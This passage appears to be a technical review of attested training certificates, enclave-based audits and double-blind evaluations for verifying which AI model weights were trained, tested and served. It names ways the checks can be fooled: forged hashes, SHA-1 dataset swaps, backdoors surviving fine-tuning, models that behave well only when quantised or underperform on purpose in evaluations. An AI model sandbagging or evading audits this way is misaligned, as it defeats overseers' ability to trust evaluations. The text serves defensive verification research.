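1. A rented machine starts from a fixed public image, and measured boot records the software in the TPM.
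2. AICert downloads the base model and the other training inputs, and records their hashes in PCR 14.
3. The machine trains the model.
4. AICert hashes the resulting weights and records the hash in PCR 8.
5. The TPM signs a quote covering all these registers, using a key that the cloud provider verifies.

AICert's checking software automatically compares the boot measurements with known values. Users must check the registers for the inputs and outputs themselves, because the correct values differ for each model.

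Huynh and Hardouin call such a certificate "irrefutable proof" of where a model came from, which is too strong. The TPM records whatever hashes the software sends it, so anyone who takes over the machine during training could record the hash of different weights. The auditor also has to trust the cloud provider, which verifies the signing key and usually runs the TPM as well. The documentation tells users to compare some input files by SHA-1, an old hash function for which people can create two different files with the same hash. An owner could therefore show reviewers a harmless dataset and train on a harmful one with the same hash.

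If AICert starts from an existing base model, the certificate identifies that model but doesn't show how it was trained. A backdoor in the base model could survive the new training. As Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge, somebody also has to review the data and code, because the certificate would be just as valid for a poisoned dataset.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a training record that doesn't need a TPM. For every training step, a program on the trainer's machine signs compact fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the step. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the program running. Outsiders can use the record to check whether particular text, such as benchmark questions, was in the training data.

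The weak point is the signing program. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer can't copy its behaviour or change it unnoticed, but the trainer controls the machine and can study the program for as long as necessary. Liu and Sharma mention a mathematical proof system as a more rigorous alternative. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* cites an overhead for such proofs of 518 to 4,200 times the normal training time for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network.

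Training inside a TEE is another option. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical, referring to TEEs without GPUs. In the tests on eight Blackwell GPUs, confidential mode slowed training only modestly, so attested fine-tuning on a single server already looks practical. Training the largest models takes many servers at once, and all of them and the connections between them would need protection.

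### Attestable Audits

Few auditors will get a complete training record for a commercial model. A more practical approach is to test the finished weights and attach the results to their hash. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to do this when the owner won't show the auditor the weights and the auditor won't show the owner the tests. (The similarly named *Attestable Audit* of 2026 is a separate proposal about source code.) It works like this:

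1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and test data.
2. If the model is too large, an enclave quantises it and signs a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the smaller one.
3. A fresh enclave starts from a public image, creates a pair of keys, and attests to its software and its public key.
4. The owner and the auditor each check this evidence. The owner then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted tests.
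5. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox and produces one overall result.
6. It signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the weights and tests, publishes the statement in a public log, and shuts down.
7. Later, the enclave that serves users accepts the weights only if their hash matches the published statement. With each answer, it sends signed evidence linking the weights, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

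The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, quantised to 4 bits, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic answers. They compared it with two ordinary servers running the same quantised model and with a GPU running the model at 16 bits:

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
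|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that inference in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. By their own prices, though, the ordinary four-core server costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, and the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

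Most of that difference comes from the enclave having no GPU. It was only about 10% slower than an ordinary server with the same number of cores, and it cost twice as much per hour because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Later measurements of confidential GPUs suggest a much smaller penalty.

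The hash has to identify the exact version of the model because versions can behave differently. The quantised model scored 51.4% on general knowledge in the enclave, while the 16-bit model scored 58.9%. The statement from step 2 proves that the quantised model came from the 16-bit one, but not that they behave alike. An owner might even train a model to behave well only in its quantised form.

A signed result is also only as informative as the tests. If 500 random prompts produce no failures, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above about 0.6% on prompts of that kind, but can't rule out failures caused by a rare trigger. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Such a model would have the same hash in tests and in normal use. And because the test data stays secret, the public must trust the auditor's judgment that the tests were adequate.

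In the prototype, everyone also has to trust Amazon, which makes the enclaves. The researchers suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that users can choose which maker's signature to trust. Repeating the audit this way makes a false result less likely, but it also makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave would expose the weights and the tests.

### Double-blind evaluations

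In 2024, OpenMined, a privacy software organisation, tried a similar idea with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2, a small, old language model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The test showed that the software worked, but neither side was protecting a valuable secret.

In the double-blind evaluations of November 2026, Trask and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on unpublished prompts, so both sides had real secrets to protect. One set of prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The evaluator for this set was AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing. In a separate test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about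 harmful content in a Singaporean context.

The general procedure has these steps:

1. The model's owner and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. That party can switch the machine off but gets no other privileges.
2. Both sides ask the machine for attestation evidence and check it.
3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and tests so that each can write compatible code.
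4. The owner uploads the weights and inference code, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and test code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either side may hide secret parts, but the hidden code may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the machine runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

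The AILuminate test ran on a Google Cloud machine with Intel's TDX and one H100 GPU, and AVERI staff decrypted and assessed the model's answers. The paper publishes no scores, so outsiders learn that the procedure worked but not how safely the model behaved. It also relies on NVIDIA's figure for the slowdown instead of measuring it. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

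Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so it could have cheated without a chip maker's help. Google and the evaluators therefore took very different risks. Google's weights stayed on its own machines, and it needed the enclave only to keep the evaluators from getting the weights. The evaluators had to rely on Google's own services to keep their prompts from Google.

The arrangement still made it much less likely that prompts would accidentally end up in a log and then in training data, which is a large part of the problem the paper describes. It offered much weaker protection against a deliberate decision by Google. Running the test on another company's cloud, with the evaluator checking Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures directly, would protect the prompts better, but Google would then have to trust the same hardware to protect its weights from a competitor.

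The paper also doesn't describe a way for a member of the public using Gemini to check that the model answering them has the weights AVERI tested.

### What must hold for the user

For a user to know that the model answering is the audited one, all of the following have to be true:

1. The audit result identifies the weights by hash, along with the system prompt, adapters, settings and filters that were in place during the tests.
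2. The server that handles the user's prompt runs measured code that hashes the weights before using them, and the attestation evidence includes that hash.
3. Nobody changes the weights in memory afterwards.
4. The prompt actually goes to those weights. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* warns that when several models share a server, an attacker may be able to manipulate the program that chooses between them without altering any model.
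5. The evidence comes from the machine at the other end of the user's connection, and not from an honest machine elsewhere.
6. The user's software checks fresh evidence, compares the hash with the audit result, and refuses to send the prompt if they differ.
7. Nobody has forged the evidence, whether by stealing a chip's key, tampering with the hardware or running the cloud dishonestly.

Attestable Audits addresses the fourth condition by signing evidence for each answer. The user can also show this evidence to a regulator if an audited model causes harm.

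The owner has to submit every new version for testing too, because an audit result applies only to the hash it names.
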